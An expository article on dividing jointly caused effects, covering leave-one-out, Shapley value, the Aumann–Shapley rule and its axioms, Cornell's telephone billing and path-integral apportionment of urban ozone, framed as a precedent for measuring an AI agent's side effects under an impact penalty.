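# Aumann–Shapley cost sharing and the attribution of pollution as precedents for measuring an AI agent's impact

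## Dividing an effect that several parties cause together

Attribution divides an effect among the parties that jointly cause it. Economists call this cost sharing when a group has to divide the cost of a facility its members all use. Atmospheric scientists face the same problem when traffic and power stations contribute to the same smog, and climate scientists face it when many countries warm the planet. The Aumann–Shapley rule is one mathematical way to make the division. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might share what its members produce together. Aumann and Shapley (1968) laid its foundation in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* by studying games with so many players that each one's influence is negligible.

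If harm is proportional to total emissions, every tonne does the same damage, so a party that releases three quarters of the tonnes causes three quarters of the damage. Dividing the harm is harder when it is accelerating, meaning each further tonne adds more harm than the one before, or saturating, meaning each further tonne adds less. In either case, the damage from one party's tonnes depends on how many tonnes the others release, and nearly every rule for dividing the harm gives different shares.

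The question also arises for an AI agent, software that acts on its own, when people and other agents are affecting the same environment. Some researchers propose restraining such an agent with an impact penalty, a term subtracted from its reward in proportion to the side effects its designers attribute to it. When a side effect accumulates from the actions of several parties, the designers need a rule for determining the agent's share.

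### Removing a party, or leaving it alone

Suppose two emitters, A and B, release the same gas. A releases 3 units and B releases 1, and the harm equals the cube of the total, so together they cause 4³ = 64 units of harm. We use a cube because it rises steeply and keeps the arithmetic simple, though real pollutants may not follow it.

Proportional division ignores the curve and divides the harm in proportion to emissions, giving 48 to A and 16 to B. It requires a common unit for everyone's contribution, which A and B have because they release the same gas.

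Any division also needs a baseline, the state of the world from which the effect is measured. In the example, the baseline is no emissions and no harm. Suppose the baseline were instead last year, when A released 2 units and B released 1, for a harm of 27. The effect to divide would then be the rise in harm from 27 to 64, and all 37 units of it would be attributed to A, because B's emissions did not change. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, warn against dividing each year's harm from a zero baseline and subtracting the results, because this follows a hypothetical path down to zero and back up instead of the change that took place. Here, that method would subtract last year's proportional shares of 18 and 9 from this year's 48 and 16, and so attribute 7 units of the increase to B.

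Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find the same dependence on a baseline in machine learning, where attribution means dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. They list three common baselines: an all-zeros input, the population average and a sample from the training data. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

With the baseline settled, the most direct test is to take one party away. Leave-one-out sets a party's share equal to the drop in the total effect when that party alone disappears:

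share of i = C(everyone) − C(everyone except i)

where C stands for the harm that a given set of emitters does. Without A only B's single unit remains, with a harm of 1, so A's share is 64 − 1 = 63. Without B the harm is 27, so B's share is 37. The two shares sum to 100, although there are only 64 units of harm to divide.

Under the one-alone method, a party's share is the effect it would have if no other party acted. The shares are 27 for A and 1 for B, which sum to 28.

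The algebra shows where the numbers go wrong. Write a for A's emissions and b for B's. Then

(a + b)³ = a³ + b³ + (3a²b + 3ab²) = 27 + 1 + 36.

The last 36 units exist only because both parties emit. Leave-one-out assigns them to each party, so it counts them twice, and one-alone assigns them to neither. When harm saturates, leave-one-out undercounts and one-alone overcounts. If harm were the square root of total emissions, there would be 2 units to divide, but the two parties' shares would add up to about 1.27 under leave-one-out and 2.73 under one-alone.

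Both rules lack completeness, the property that the shares add up exactly to the total effect, which economists call budget balance or efficiency. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) contrasts leave-one-out, which it calls marginal contribution, with the Shapley value on this point. A leave-one-out figure can still be correct without completeness. If A shut down and B carried on, harm would fall by 63, and a regulator deciding whether to close A may want to know exactly that. But 63 and 37 describe different hypothetical situations, so they can't be treated as shares of a single total.

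### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value removes the double counting by adding the parties one at a time, each at its full emissions, and assigning each party the harm that its arrival adds. If A comes first, it adds 27 and B then adds 37. If B comes first, it adds 1 and A then adds 63. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the rule takes the average, which is (27 + 63)/2 = 45 for A and (37 + 1)/2 = 19 for B. The averages sum to 64 because the increments do in each order.

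For any number of parties the formula, as Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, gives it, is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [ C(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − C(Pᵢ) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of party i, and n is the number of parties. The sum runs over all n! orders R in which the parties could arrive, and Pᵢ is the set of parties that come before i in the order R. The bracket is the harm that i adds on arrival. Many orders put the same parties before i, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* groups these orders using factorial weights, which gives the same answer with fewer terms.

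With only two parties, each party's Shapley value is the midpoint between its leave-one-out and one-alone values. It assigns each party the effect it would have caused alone plus half of the 36 joint units, or 18. Splitting the joint units evenly may seem unfair to B, which released a quarter of the gas.

### Averaging along the diagonal

The Aumann–Shapley rule divides the harm as if A and B had raised their emissions from zero together, rather than one after the other, with both always at the same fraction t of their actual levels. At t = ½, A is at 1.5 units and B at 0.5. A party's marginal effect is the change in total harm from one more small unit of its contribution. The rule averages this effect over the whole rise from zero to the actual levels.

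In the example the total at fraction t is 4t, and the marginal effect of a unit is the slope of the cube at that point, 3(4t)² = 48t². It is 3 a quarter of the way up, 12 at halfway and 48 at the end. Its average over the whole climb is 16. A has 3 units and B has 1, so the shares are 48 and 16. The general formula is

xᵢ = qᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂qᵢ)(tq) dt

where xᵢ is party i's share, qᵢ is the amount it contributes and q is the list of everybody's amounts. C(q) is the harm those amounts do together, and ∂C/∂qᵢ is the marginal effect of party i. The expression tq means that all the amounts stand at the fraction t of their actual levels, and the integral from 0 to 1 takes the average over the climb.

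Averaging makes the shares add up to the total harm. Using only the marginal effect at the final level, where one more unit does 48 units of harm, would attribute 144 to A and 48 to B, which together are three times the actual harm. Sun and Sundararajan show the same mistake with a firm's import bill, which is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by its marginal effect at the final values gives a total increase of 130.5, but the bill rose by only 86. The Aumann–Shapley rule divides the 86 into about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate.

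A rectangle 3 units wide for A's emissions and 1 unit high for B's shows how this relates to the Shapley value. The bottom left corner is the baseline and the top right is the actual emissions. Along any path from one corner to the other, one can add up the marginal effects of A's steps and of B's steps separately. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Buying a Shareable Resource* (Kamble and Walrand, 2018) describes the main cost-sharing rules in terms of such paths. The Shapley value, in the form that handles quantities, averages the paths that run along the edges, while the Aumann–Shapley rule follows the diagonal. Serial cost sharing, which the paper also covers, follows a bent line on which both emitters rise together to 1 unit each and then A continues alone. That path gives A 60 and B only 4.

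Every such path satisfies completeness, because the steps along it add up to the total. But B's share of the 64 can be anywhere from 1 to 37 depending on the path, so completeness alone gives no reason to prefer the diagonal. Economists have looked for a reason mostly in axioms.

Sometimes the choice of path makes no difference. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley rule agree exactly when the function is a sum of terms that each either involve only one party or are products in which no party's amount is raised to a power above one. The rules therefore agree when harm equals the square of the total, since the only joint term is 2ab, and both give A 12 and B 4. They differ when harm equals the cube of the total, which has the joint terms 3a²b and 3ab². The Aumann–Shapley rule gives A two thirds of 3a²b, because A's amount enters twice and B's once, and one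 third of 3ab². Of the 36 joint units, A therefore bears 18 + 3 = 21 and B bears 9 + 6 = 15, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them 18.

### Counting A as three emitters

Now suppose that A is a company with three identical plants, each releasing 1 unit, and that the official keeping the accounts lists each plant separately. The list then has four entries instead of two, but the gas and the harm are the same.

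The four emitters are alike, so the Shapley value gives each of them 16. The company's total rises from 45 to 48 and B's share drops from 19 to 16, only because the list of emitters changed. The last column of the table shows the company's total under each rule.

| Rule | A | B | Sum | A's total as three emitters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 63 | 37 | 100 | 111 |
| One-alone | 27 | 1 | 28 | 3 |
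| Proportional division | 48 | 16 | 64 | 48 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 19 | 64 | 48 |
| Aumann–Shapley rule | 48 | 16 | 64 | 48 |

The shares change because splitting A gives B more possible positions in the order of arrival. When A is a single party, B arrives either first, where it adds 1, or last, where it adds 37. When A is three parties, B can also arrive second or third, where it adds 7 or 19. The four positions are equally likely, so B's average is 16. If the official kept cutting A into finer pieces and left B whole, the Shapley total for A would rise towards 49.5.

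Under the Aumann–Shapley rule, by contrast, a party's total share does not change when someone counts it as several smaller parties, a property called splitting invariance. The rule sets a charge per unit, here the average marginal effect of 16, and multiplies it by the number of units. It therefore charges three plants of 1 unit 16 each and one plant of 3 units 48. Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, calls this property "No Merging or Splitting" and studies it for goods that come in whole units. For such goods, the Aumann–Shapley price is the Shapley value with every unit entered as its own player.

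The Shapley value approaches the Aumann–Shapley rule as the players become small. Neyman's exact statement is that if harm is a smooth function of the players' combined weights and every weight is tiny, each player's Shapley value is very close to the integral along the diagonal. *Values and Derivatives*, a paper on the theory behind the formula, explains this in terms of sampling. A tiny player who arrives at a random moment finds a cross-section of the whole population already there, so its share is its marginal contribution to such a cross-section, averaged over all sizes. In the rectangle, the edge paths become staircases with ever smaller steps, and nearly all of them stay close to the diagonal.

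The flaw in the Shapley value amounted to 3 units out of 64 in the example, but it can be much larger. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider payments to people who supply training data for machine learning. If two suppliers' data are worth something only in combination, the Shapley value gives each supplier half. If one of them registers under two names, and the data are useful only when all three accounts take part, each account gets a third, so the supplier with two accounts collects two thirds. With k accounts, that supplier's share is k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows.

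Splitting can also lower a party's combined share. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) shows that a voter who divides a block of votes between two identities can at most double its Shapley-based measure of power, but can also lose most of it, by a factor that grows with the number of voters. In the emissions example, if harm equals total emissions raised to the power 1.5, there are 8 units of harm to divide, and A's Shapley share falls from about 6.1 to 6 when its plants are counted separately. When blame rather than payment is being divided, a party wants a smaller share, so A in the cubic example would have good reason to present itself as one firm.

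### When the rule is just proportional division

In the table the Aumann–Shapley rule and proportional division agree to the last digit. This holds whenever all the parties release the same substance and only the total matters. Write the harm as F(Q), where Q is the sum of all the amounts and F(0) = 0. One more unit then has the same marginal effect whoever releases it, so at each point of the climb every party faces the same slope F′(tQ). The average of that slope from zero to the full total is F(Q)/Q, the average harm per unit, and the formula becomes

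xᵢ = qᵢ · F(Q)/Q.

The bend in the curve affects the total harm but not the proportion assigned to each party. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin call this result average cost pricing and use it as one of the two axioms from which they derive the rule.

For a case of this kind, the Aumann–Shapley rule therefore gives the same result as proportional division, a much older idea. The integral is useful when the contributions are of different kinds. Suppose that A and B release two different gases that do harm only in combination, and that the harm is a²b, which comes to 9 with the same amounts as before. Proportional division cannot be used here, because a unit of one gas has no set equivalent in units of the other. One-alone gives zero to both, leave-one-out gives 9 to both, and the Shapley value gives each 4.5. The Aumann–Shapley rule gives A 6 and B 3,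 because the harm responds twice as strongly to a given percentage change in A's gas as to the same change in B's. Measuring either gas in kilograms instead of tonnes does not change those shares.

### Presence and quantity

The two rules give different numbers because the Shapley value treats each party as either present or absent. Its formula uses the effect of A joining with all 3 of its units, but never the effect of A releasing only 2. The Aumann–Shapley rule treats the contribution as a quantity that could have been a little larger or smaller, and it makes no difference which party made it.

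Whether to treat each party as either wholly present or wholly absent depends on the case. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides an electricity network's carbon emissions among its generators and consumers. For each possible group of them, the method recalculates which power stations would run and how much carbon they would emit. This works well for a generator that is either connected or not. For a gas that anyone can release in any amount, all-or-nothing treatment looks arbitrary, and the result then depends on who counts as one party, which is often a legal or administrative accident.

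The two rules also require different knowledge. The Shapley value requires knowing what would happen with whole parties missing, in a number of combinations that doubles with every party added. The Aumann–Shapley rule requires only the states along one path, but also how quickly the effect changes with each party's activity at each state. A world in which every party runs at 40 per cent may be just as hypothetical as a world without A.

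The Aumann–Shapley rule saves a large amount of computation. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on simulated societies of AI agents, reports that the largest earlier Shapley studies of such systems covered about a thousand agents. It used the Aumann–Shapley rule to divide measures of online activity among 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky. The paper studies social phenomena rather than harm, and it cautions that a large share is not a claim about what would have happened without that party. The same caution applies to A and B. A's share of the 64 is 48, but the harm would have been lower by 63 if A had released nothing.

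## Cornell's telephone bill and the axioms of Aumann–Shapley pricing

Aumann and Shapley set out their theory in full in a 1974 book on non-atomic games, in which the players form a continuum, like the points on a line. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), all at Cornell University, were the first to use it to divide a real bill, in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*. An institution that buys telephone service in bulk has to recover the cost from many small users, and the three researchers wanted rates that were fair and covered all costs.

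According to Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Cornell adopted Aumann–Shapley pricing for its internal telephone billing. Any one call is a negligible part of the traffic, so a continuum of players is a reasonable approximation. Treating calls as the players also avoids having to decide whether the player is a person, a department or a faculty. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, use a heap of several types of corn to explain how prices are derived from the game. Every speck of corn is a player, and the cost of a group of players is the cost of producing that part of the heap. The price of each type is the value the theory gives to one unit of it. Similarly, the rate for each kind of call is the Aumann–Shapley formula without the factor qᵢ,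 which gives a charge per unit instead of a party's whole share.

A transport problem from Samet and colleagues illustrates such prices with numbers. Two depots hold 20 loads each, and two towns need 20 loads each. Delivering a load from the first depot costs 10 to town 1 and 15 to town 2. From the second depot, it costs 1,000 to town 1 and 1,500 to town 2. The cheapest plan supplies town 2 from the first depot and town 1 from the second, for a total of 300 + 20,000 = 20,300. If each town paid for its own deliveries, town 1 would pay almost everything, although it is cheaper to reach from either depot. Charging each town the cost of one more load, which is 1,000 for town 1 and 1,005 for town 2, would collect 40,100, nearly twice the total cost.

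The Aumann–Shapley price for each town is the average cost of another load as both towns' orders grow together from zero. For the first half of that growth, the cheap depot can supply both towns, so another load costs 10 in town 1 and 15 in town 2. For the second half, the cheap depot is full, and another load costs 1,000 in town 1. In town 2 it costs 1,005, because it comes from the cheap depot for 15 and moves one of town 1's loads to the expensive depot, which adds 990. The prices are therefore 505 and 510, and 20 loads at each price recover exactly 20,300.

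Samet and colleagues limit their analysis to settings such as a public monopoly that has to cover its costs. In a market with many small producers and consumers, competition would set the prices, and they would generally differ from Aumann–Shapley prices.

### The axioms

The Cornell rates rested on game theory, and a university's accountants may not care about games whose players are tiny amounts of a good. In 1982 two papers derived the same prices from statements about costs alone. *Allocation of Shared Costs* (Billera and Heath, 1982) proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman independently derived the same rule from five axioms. The table gives these five, where pᵢ(C, q) is the price per unit of good i when the cost function is C and the amounts are q.

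| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | The prices recover exactly the total cost | Σ qᵢpᵢ(C, q) = C(q) |
| Additivity | If the cost is the sum of two costs, each price is the sum of two prices | pᵢ(C + D, q) = pᵢ(C, q) + pᵢ(D, q) |
| Positivity | If producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative | C non-decreasing up to q ⇒ pᵢ(C, q) ≥ 0 |
| Consistency | Goods that have the same effect on the cost have the same price | C(q) = F(q₁ + … + qₙ) ⇒ pᵢ(C, q) = p(F, q₁ + … + qₙ) |
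| Rescaling | A change of units changes the price to match | D(q) = C(λ₁q₁, …, λₙqₙ) ⇒ pᵢ(D, q) = λᵢpᵢ(C, (λ₁q₁, …, λₙqₙ)) |

Cost sharing is the same axiom as completeness. Samet and Tauman illustrate consistency with a factory that makes red and blue cars. If only the total number of cars affects the cost, a red car and a blue car should have the same price. Together with cost sharing, this makes the price of each car the average cost of a car. Rescaling ensures that the price per tonne is 1,000 times the price per kilogram.

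### Why they leave only one rule

Average cost pricing seems to settle only the easy cases, in which all the goods are alike. Additivity extends it to the rest. Take again the harm a²b from two different gases, with 3 units from A and 1 from B. One can rewrite it in terms of cubes:

6a²b = (2a + b)³ − 2(a + b)³ − 6a³ + b³

Each term on the right depends on a single total. In the first, every unit of A's gas counts double, so A has 6 of the 7 units and is assigned 294 of the 343, and B gets the other 49. The second term gives −96 to A and −32 to B. All of the third term, −162, goes to A, and all of the last, 1, goes to B. The sums are 36 for A and 18 for B. Dividing by 6 gives the Aumann–Shapley shares, 6 and 3, without using an integral or a path.

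Samet and Tauman's proof does the same for every smooth function. Any polynomial is a combination of powers like the ones above, and polynomials can approximate any smooth cost function and its slopes as closely as one likes. Positivity and additivity together ensure that cost functions with nearly the same slopes have nearly the same prices, so the polynomials' prices converge to a single set of prices for the original function.

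They also show how much of the work cost sharing does. Without it, the other four axioms still require every price to have the form

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂C/∂qᵢ)(tq) dμ(t)

where μ is some way of weighting the points of the climb. The diagonal path is therefore already settled, and only the weights are open. Putting all the weight on the last point, t = 1, gives marginal-cost pricing, which charges everyone the cost of one more unit at the final level. It satisfies the other four axioms but generally collects the wrong total, as it did with the two towns. Only equal weights satisfy cost sharing for every cost function.

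Two of the theorem's conditions matter for pollution. The cost must be zero when all amounts are zero, so the prices do not divide a fixed cost that would arise anyway, and the cost function must be smooth. Samet and colleagues extend the result to functions with some kinks, such as the one in the transport problem, where the cheap depot fills up. But they note that the formula fails when the cost equals the larger of two amounts and the amounts are equal, because the kink then runs along the whole diagonal from zero to those amounts. At each point on it, adding a unit of either good raises the cost, while removing a unit of just one changes nothing, so there is no single marginal effect to average.

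### The dispute over average cost

Even when the goods are identical, average cost pricing can make a small party pay for a large party's growth. In the earlier example, where harm is the cube of total emissions, suppose A's emissions increase from 3 units to 10. Total harm rises from 64 to 1,331, and B's share rises from 16 to 121, although B still releases 1 unit.

Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed a rule without this effect. The party with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what the total cost would be if every party demanded that amount. The party with the next smallest demand pays the same amount, plus an equal share of the extra cost of raising its own demand and those of all the larger parties to its level. This continues up to the largest party, which alone pays the extra cost of the final increase. In the cubic example, B's share is 4, half the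 harm of 2 units, however much A emits.

This protects B only because the harm accelerates. If harm were the square root of total emissions, B would pay about 0.71 under serial cost sharing and 0.5 under average cost pricing, because the first units do the most harm and B would pay for half of them. Serial shares also depend heavily on how the parties are listed. If the official enters A's three plants separately, all four emitters are the same size and each pays 16, so B's share quadruples. Anyone who objects to this dependence has a reason to accept average cost pricing. Sprumont showed, for goods in whole units, that a ban on gaining from splits or mergers can replace the average-cost axiom.

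Friedman and Moulin compared the rules by asking which desirable properties are compatible. They considered only rules that satisfy additivity and the dummy axiom, which gives a zero share to a party whose contribution never affects the cost. Their comparison includes the Shapley–Shubik method, the version of the Shapley value that handles quantities.

| Method | Independent of units | Share never falls when own amount rises | Cap on shares for identical goods | Average cost for identical goods |
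|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley–Shubik | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serial cost sharing | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each method has two of the four properties. Friedman and Moulin proved that no other combination of them is compatible with additivity and the dummy axiom, so none of these rules can be given a third property from the table. The cap limits how much large users can raise a small user's charge. If A were as small as B in the cubic example, the two together would do 8 units of harm, but at A's actual size average cost pricing charges B alone for 16.

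Serial cost shares depend on the units of measurement because the method compares the parties' amounts to find the smaller one, and that comparison means little when the amounts are tonnes of different gases. If the harm is a²b, with 3 units from A and 1 from B, the serial shares are about 8.67 and 0.33. If A's gas is recorded in a unit three times as large, both amounts are 1 and the shares become 6 and 3.

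### A share that falls as the party emits more

The Aumann–Shapley rule has a different failure, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to restrain a polluter. Suppose two gases do harm only in combination and the scarcer one limits the harm, so that total harm is C = xy/(x + y), where x and y are the amounts released by the first and second parties. If y is 1 and the first party raises x from 1 to 3, total harm rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

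The marginal effect of the first party's gas is y²/(x + y)². Multiplying both amounts by the same fraction leaves this unchanged, so it is constant along the diagonal and there is nothing to average. The first party's share is

x · y²/(x + y)²

which is 0.25 when x = 1 and 3/16 = 0.1875 when x = 3. The party has tripled its emissions, but its price per unit has dropped to a quarter of what it was. The second party has changed nothing, and its share rises from 0.25 to 0.5625. If x keeps growing, total harm approaches 1 while the first party's share approaches zero, so a party could reduce its charge by emitting more.

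The Shapley value always splits this harm equally between the two parties, because neither gas does any harm alone. The first party's share therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Serial cost sharing raises that share to 0.5, because it assigns the whole increase in harm to the first party. The function xy/(x + y) is not smooth at zero, but adding a tiny constant to the denominator makes it smooth and barely changes the shares.

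The problem does not arise when marginal costs increase. The Aumann–Shapley rule is then monotone, an observation that Sun and Sundararajan credit to Redekop. A party's share is its amount times its average marginal effect, so if the marginal effect never falls as the amount grows, the share cannot fall either. The share also cannot fall when all the parties release the same gas and more gas never reduces the harm, because a party that emits more then has a larger fraction of a total that is at least as large. A share can fall only when the contributions differ in kind and a marginal effect declines, as when one ingredient becomes plentiful and the other is scarce.

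### When the function is already known

The uniqueness theorems concern a rule that must work for every possible cost function. Sun and Sundararajan object that people who divide an effect usually know the function before they choose the rule. For that one function, several rules may satisfy every axiom, and the theorems give no reason to choose among them. Sun and Sundararajan also repeat Friedman and Moulin's complaint that the average-cost axiom is unnatural because it applies to only some of the cases a rule must cover.

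They therefore looked for a smaller class of functions in which weaker axioms are enough, and chose the multilinear functions. These are sums of products in which no variable has a power above one, such as the firm's import bill. Within this class, exactly one method satisfies all five of their axioms, which do not include average cost. The first two are additivity and the dummy axiom. The third is that the shares must not depend on the names of the variables. The fourth is that a variable that rose must not get a negative share if the function only increases with it. The fifth is that the shares must not depend on the units or the zero point of a scale, so that temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit give the same result.

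The values of a multilinear function at the corners of the box, where each variable has either its old or its new value, determine the function everywhere. Any path through the box therefore gives the same shares as some weighted average over the orders in which the variables could change. Because the method doesn't depend on units or zero points, the weights are the same for all amounts, and because it ignores the variables' names, the weights are equal. This gives the Shapley–Shubik method. The Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies the same five axioms, so the two agree on multilinear functions.

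The two rules give different results for the cube of total emissions and for xy/(x + y), but both satisfy the five axioms, so the axioms don't determine which one to use. For harms like these, someone has to decide whether average cost matters more than monotonicity.

Even within the class, the answer depends on how the accountant defines the variables. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser that pays for 100 clicks on search pages at $1 each and 100 clicks on other websites at 1 cent each. Later both prices double and clicks on the other websites grow to 10,000, so spending rises from $101 to $400. Using total clicks and the average price, the accountant attributes about −$2,397 to the price change, because the average price per click fell from 50.5 cents to about 4. Treating the two kinds of click separately and adding the results, the accountant attributes $150.50 to the price changes.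 Sun and Sundararajan prefer the second calculation because every price went up.

### Additivity

The Aumann–Shapley rule, the Shapley–Shubik method and serial cost sharing are all additive, so this axiom holds whichever of them is used. Its appeal is practical, as in Samet and Tauman's example of a cost that consists of labour and raw materials. Similarly, if an emission damages both health and crops, an official can divide the two damages separately and add the shares, or divide the combined damage, and each emitter's total will be the same.

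Samet and Tauman also show that additivity follows from two other principles. Aggregation requires the price of a bundle to equal the sum of the prices of its contents. Separability requires that when a firm can make two groups of goods independently, such as cars and shoes, the prices in each group depend only on that group's costs. A tonne of smoke can be treated as a bundle of one tonne that harms only lungs and one tonne that harms only crops. Separability prices each imaginary kind of smoke from its own damage, and aggregation adds the two prices. A critic of additivity must therefore also reject at least one of these principles.

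Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, argue against relying on linearity, which is additivity plus the requirement that doubling the function doubles the shares. They study the Shapley value as a tool for ranking, for instance to find which training data improve a machine-learning model. To test a ranking, they add the players one by one, from the highest-ranked down, and sum the group's value after each addition, with a higher sum indicating a better ranking.

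They prove that with three or more players, one can change the value function in a way that leaves every player's Shapley value the same but moves the best ranking into a different set of rankings. They also construct two value functions for four players. Ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible ranking for each function but the worst possible ranking for their sum, even though the Shapley values add up as the axiom requires.

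The example shows that additivity can have strange consequences, but its functions are unlike most costs. In the first function, player 1 lowers the value by 7 when it joins alone and raises it by 11 when it joins players 2 and 4. The theorem also allows alterations that make the value fall as players join. Nonlinear rules lose information too, since any method that turns the sixteen values of a four-player game into four shares must discard most of what they contain.

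Dividing a bill also has a different aim. The shares must add up to the bill, and there is no independent way to test which order of adding the payers is right. Li and colleagues' argument is stronger when a regulator uses the shares to decide whom to shut down first. In that case it also applies to the Aumann–Shapley rule, because two harm functions that match near the diagonal give the same shares even if they differ completely in how much harm remains when A stops.

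Most of the nonlinear methods that Li and colleagues propose also lack completeness, so they could rank A and B but not divide 64 units of harm between them. In experiments on 12 datasets, a nonlinear method had the highest average score on 10, sometimes by a very small margin, and no single method was best on every dataset. The egalitarian least core, a nonlinear method that does satisfy completeness, beat the best linear method on 5 of the 12.

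## Urban ozone and the path-integral method

In *Path-integral method for the source apportionment of photochemical pollutants*, Dunker (2015) used the Aumann–Shapley formula to divide smog among the sources that cause it, a task that atmospheric scientists call source apportionment. The paper does not base the formula on axioms about fairness. For soot that drifts through the air unchanged, a modeller can do this by addition, labelling each source's particles and counting them where they arrive. Ozone is harder to apportion because it forms in the air from other gases, and the amount that forms is not proportional to any of them.

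### How ozone forms

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) come mostly from burning fuel in engines and power stations. Volatile organic compounds (VOCs) come from petrol, solvents, exhaust and trees. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. The nitric oxide can then react with ozone and turn back into nitrogen dioxide, so these reactions alone leave little lasting ozone. As VOCs break down, they produce radicals, which are short-lived and very reactive molecules. The radicals turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone accumulates.

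More NOx therefore has two opposite effects on ozone. It raises ozone by supplying more nitrogen dioxide for sunlight to split. It also lowers ozone, because fresh nitric oxide destroys it and nitrogen dioxide captures radicals that would otherwise help form it. Adding NOx raises ozone where NOx is scarce compared with VOC, as in much of the countryside, and lowers it where NOx is plentiful, as in many city centres. There, removing a little NOx can make the smog worse.

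An invented formula has the same bend as the real chemistry:

ozone = 2vn + 2n − 3n²

Here n and v are the NOx and VOC emissions as fractions of their actual levels, and ozone is measured from its natural level. At full emissions ozone is 1. Halving NOx raises it to 1.25, but removing all NOx lowers it to 0.

### The equation and its path

Dunker starts from a rule of elementary calculus. If a quantity depends on one variable, adding up its slope from a to b gives the difference between its values at b and at a. With several sources, the method gives each source m a factor λₘ that scales its emissions, from 0 when the source is off to 1 at its actual level. As the factors rise, each small step changes the ozone concentration c by the marginal effect of each source times the size of its step. Summing the steps gives

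c(all at 1) − c(all at 0) = Σₘ ∫_P (∂c/∂λₘ) dλₘ

where P is the path by which the factors rise. Dunker defines each source's contribution as its own term in the sum. Completeness therefore comes from calculus and needs no axiom.

On the diagonal path every factor equals the same number u, and the contribution of source m becomes the average of ∂c/∂λₘ as u goes from 0 to 1. If the source emits an amount qₘ, raising λₘ by one per cent adds one per cent of qₘ, so ∂c/∂λₘ = qₘ · ∂c/∂qₘ. The contribution is therefore

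qₘ ∫₀¹ (∂c/∂qₘ)(uq) du

which is the Aumann–Shapley formula in other letters. The baseline here is air with natural emissions only, and this air already contains some ozone. Dunker divides only the human-made increment, the difference between ozone with all emissions and ozone with natural emissions alone. That increment is zero at the baseline, as the economists' theorem requires.

Dunker describes the equation as exact and says that only its use in atmospheric modelling is new. When a referee asked where else people had applied it, Dunker named thermodynamics in his *Replies to Reviewer 1* and said that he knew of no other field. The agreement with Aumann and Shapley is therefore a mathematical coincidence, not further evidence that the rule is fair. The economists' axioms select the diagonal path, but Dunker's equation holds for every path and does not determine which one to use.

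Dunker's comparison with thermodynamics shows why the choice of path matters. The energy of a gas depends only on its temperature and volume, so the change in energy between two states is a definite number. But how much of that change came from heat and how much from work depends on how the gas got from one state to the other. In the analogy, the increment in ozone corresponds to the change in energy and the sources' shares correspond to heat and work, so the shares can't be determined without specifying a path.

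The simplest case is a harm equal to xy, where the sources x and y each rise from 0 to 1. The total harm is 1 unit, all of it due to their interaction. The marginal effect of x is y, which averages ½ along the diagonal, where x and y rise together, so each source gets half. If x rises first, it adds nothing because y is still zero, and y then gets the whole unit because x is already at 1. On any such edge path, the source added last gets the whole interaction. Dunker's own formulas start from full emissions, where each source's marginal effect already includes the whole interaction. They therefore subtract the interaction from one source's share, which leaves that source with nothing when the harm is xy.

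Modellers follow an edge path when they switch sources off one after another and record each drop in ozone. This needs no integration, but the results depend on the order. Averaging each source's results over every order would give its Shapley value.

### Three days in a model atmosphere

Dunker tested the method on a reduced version of CAMx, an air quality model, with the full set of ozone reactions but only two stacked boxes of air. The lower box grows from 100 to 300 metres deep during the day and draws in cleaner air from above. In the evening it shrinks and leaves pollution aloft, some of which mixes down again the next day. The simulation covered three days in June and began with clean air. Dunker took the emissions from US national totals for 2008 and gave the human-made ones five times the weight of the natural ones, to resemble a city.

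Human emissions were split into five source categories: fuel combustion, industry, on-road vehicles, non-road vehicles and all other human sources. Dunker calculated separate contributions for the VOC, carbon monoxide, NOx and nitrous acid from each category, twenty in all, and added them up by category. A full Shapley calculation for twenty parties would need more than a million simulations.

With natural emissions only, daily ozone peaked at 47 to 52 parts per billion (ppb). With all emissions, the peak rose from 75 ppb on the first day to 151 ppb on the third, as pollution carried over from day to day. During the first twelve hours, human emissions lowered ozone because newly emitted nitric oxide destroyed it.

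Each point on a path requires its own run of the model, so Dunker compared ways of estimating the integrals from a few points. Averaging the marginal effects at the two ends of the diagonal gave shares whose sum was wrong by 66 ppb on average, while the average size of the increment was only 35 ppb. The error was this large because the first units of NOx raise ozone very steeply in air that contains almost no NOx, and the effect then fades quickly. Using three points, placed closer together near the baseline, reduced the average error to 1.6 ppb. This check covers only the sum of the shares, so it would miss errors in individual shares that cancel out.

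Extrapolating down from present emissions would take fewer runs, but according to Dunker's replies it is generally accurate only for cuts of up to 50 per cent, because the chemistry behaves differently beyond that.

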